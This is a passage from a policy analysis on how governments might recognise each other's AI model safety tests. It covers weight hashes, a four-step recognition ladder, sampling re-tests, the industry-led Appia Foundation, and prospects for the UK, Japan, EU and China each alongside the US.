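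Models also change after testing. A developer could show that the weights are the same by giving regulators a cryptographic hash of the tested version, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The AI Office, which can demand access to a model's weights, could check that the code matches. But the same weights can become more dangerous if the developer adds a new tool or someone finds better prompts. A recognised result would therefore need an expiry date and a list of changes that require a new test.

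Governments also have few testers to recognise. The FDA's criteria for a "capable" drug inspectorate include legal power to inspect, adequate resources, trained staff, protection against conflicts of interest and the ability to act on what it finds. By similar criteria, CAISI would fall short on money and legal powers, AISI on legal powers, and the AI Office on staff. The first recognised testers would therefore probably have obvious weaknesses.

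### A ladder from methods to acceptance

Governments could build up recognition in four steps:

| Step | What a government gets | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | A procedure it can run itself | Agreement on the procedure, and a model that several laboratories can use to compare results |
| Shared reports | Foreign results with the settings behind them | A common format, secure channels, and legal power or the developer's consent to share |
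| Witnessed or joint testing | Its own staff's view of the test | Cleared staff, access to the model and time before release |
| Full acceptance | A result it can use without testing again | Competent and regularly audited testers, expiry dates, a way to suspend recognition, and legal authority to rely on a foreign result |

The Network's members have started on the first step. The American and British institutes exchanged findings on unreleased models in 2024 and also ran their tests in parallel, so they have done some of the third step without completing the first. Governments don't have to take the steps in order, and they can be on different steps for different tests. For example, they might fully accept a multiple-choice biology score while still sending observers to a simulated cyberattack.

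Even if the two institutes shared reports, officials could hold back unfavourable results. The institutes could guard against this by exchanging lists of planned tests in advance, so that each would notice a missing report. Witnesses offer better protection, because a British tester who watched the test in Washington would already know the result.

Governments can fully accept each other's results and still repeat some tests. In the earlier example with 20 models a year and ten governments, suppose one government tests each model and each of the other nine repeats a random tenth of the tests. There would be 38 evaluations instead of 200, and the chance that at least one other government repeats a given test would be 61% (1 − 0.9^9). If the nine took turns instead of choosing at random, the same 18 repeats would cover 18 of the 20 models.

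### Appia

Companies may agree on a common format for test evidence before governments do. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, launched the Appia Foundation to write specifications for assessing AI (Linux Foundation, 2026). OpenAI helped found it, and the 13 initial members also include Google, Microsoft, Siemens and Nemko, whose business includes testing and certification. Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not among the initial members.

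Appia plans two layers of specifications. One will contain requirements and guidance, and the other will explain how to assess whether a product meets them. Both layers will build on international standards such as those of ISO and IEC. They are meant to let companies reuse evidence. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment system that runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI would supply evidence that the model meets the relevant specifications, and the software company would add evidence about the parts it built, so nobody would have to assess the whole system from scratch.

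OpenAI hopes that the resulting common language will help national and international institutions "trust each other's work". Appia could help with shared methods and reports. But it can't provide full acceptance of test results, because only a government can decide to rely on a foreign result, and none of Appia's initial members is a government.

According to Nemko Digital, the members write the specifications in working groups open to all of them. Developers therefore help write the criteria for judging their own products, alongside a company that could earn money from the assessments. This is common in industrial standards, but governments could have their own institutes check a specification before using it. They should be especially careful about reusing evidence on dangerous capabilities. A model that was harmless in a chat window might be able to attack a network after another company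 gives it software tools, so the combined product may need its own test.

### Prospects for four pairs of countries

The judgements here are inferences from how each pair has behaved, not reports of negotiations.

Britain and the United States are the most likely to reach witnessed testing, perhaps within two years. They have tested unreleased models side by side, and their intelligence agencies already exchange classified information. A separate agreement that took effect in January 2021 also let them keep recognizing each other's drug inspections after Britain left the EU. But a new agreement on AI would have to guarantee Britain's AISI time with each model. Full acceptance is less likely, because AISI has little reason to stop testing and American agencies would probably insist on checking for themselves whether a model can attack American systems.

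Japan and the United States could probably share reports soon. In 2025 their institutes agreed to work together on measurement, and the two countries already have a recognition agreement for aeronautical products. Japan has also had a security-clearance system for sensitive economic information since 2025, which should make it easier for it to receive confidential results. A useful exchange would draw on each side's strengths, with Japan accepting CAISI's results on cyberattacks and CAISI accepting Japanese results on whether safeguards work in Japanese. If Japan accepted American results more generally, it would probably do so informally at first, since its AI law doesn't require a certificate.

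The EU and the United States will probably get as far as sharing reports and perhaps running some joint tests, but full acceptance would require a change to the AI Act. Accepting results should be easier for AI than for drugs in one respect, because CAISI would have to assess only the AI Office rather than 27 national authorities. But the FDA's assessments took about five years even with willing partners. A dispute over tariffs or fines could also easily interrupt the work. The United States has less reason to make a deal while its own law doesn't require a test, because accepting European results wouldn't save American developers anything at home.

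China and the United States will probably agree only on shared testing methods for now. The measurement arrangement is the best precedent, because it lets their institutes compare results on the same object without trusting each other's government. In the joint test of an open-weight model suggested earlier, each laboratory could send its score to a third institute before seeing the other's, so that neither could adjust its result to match. Sharing reports on unreleased models would require much more trust than the two countries now have. Even if they agreed to accept each other's results, both would remain free to act alone in an emergency. They had an aviation safety agreement in 2019, and China still grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did.
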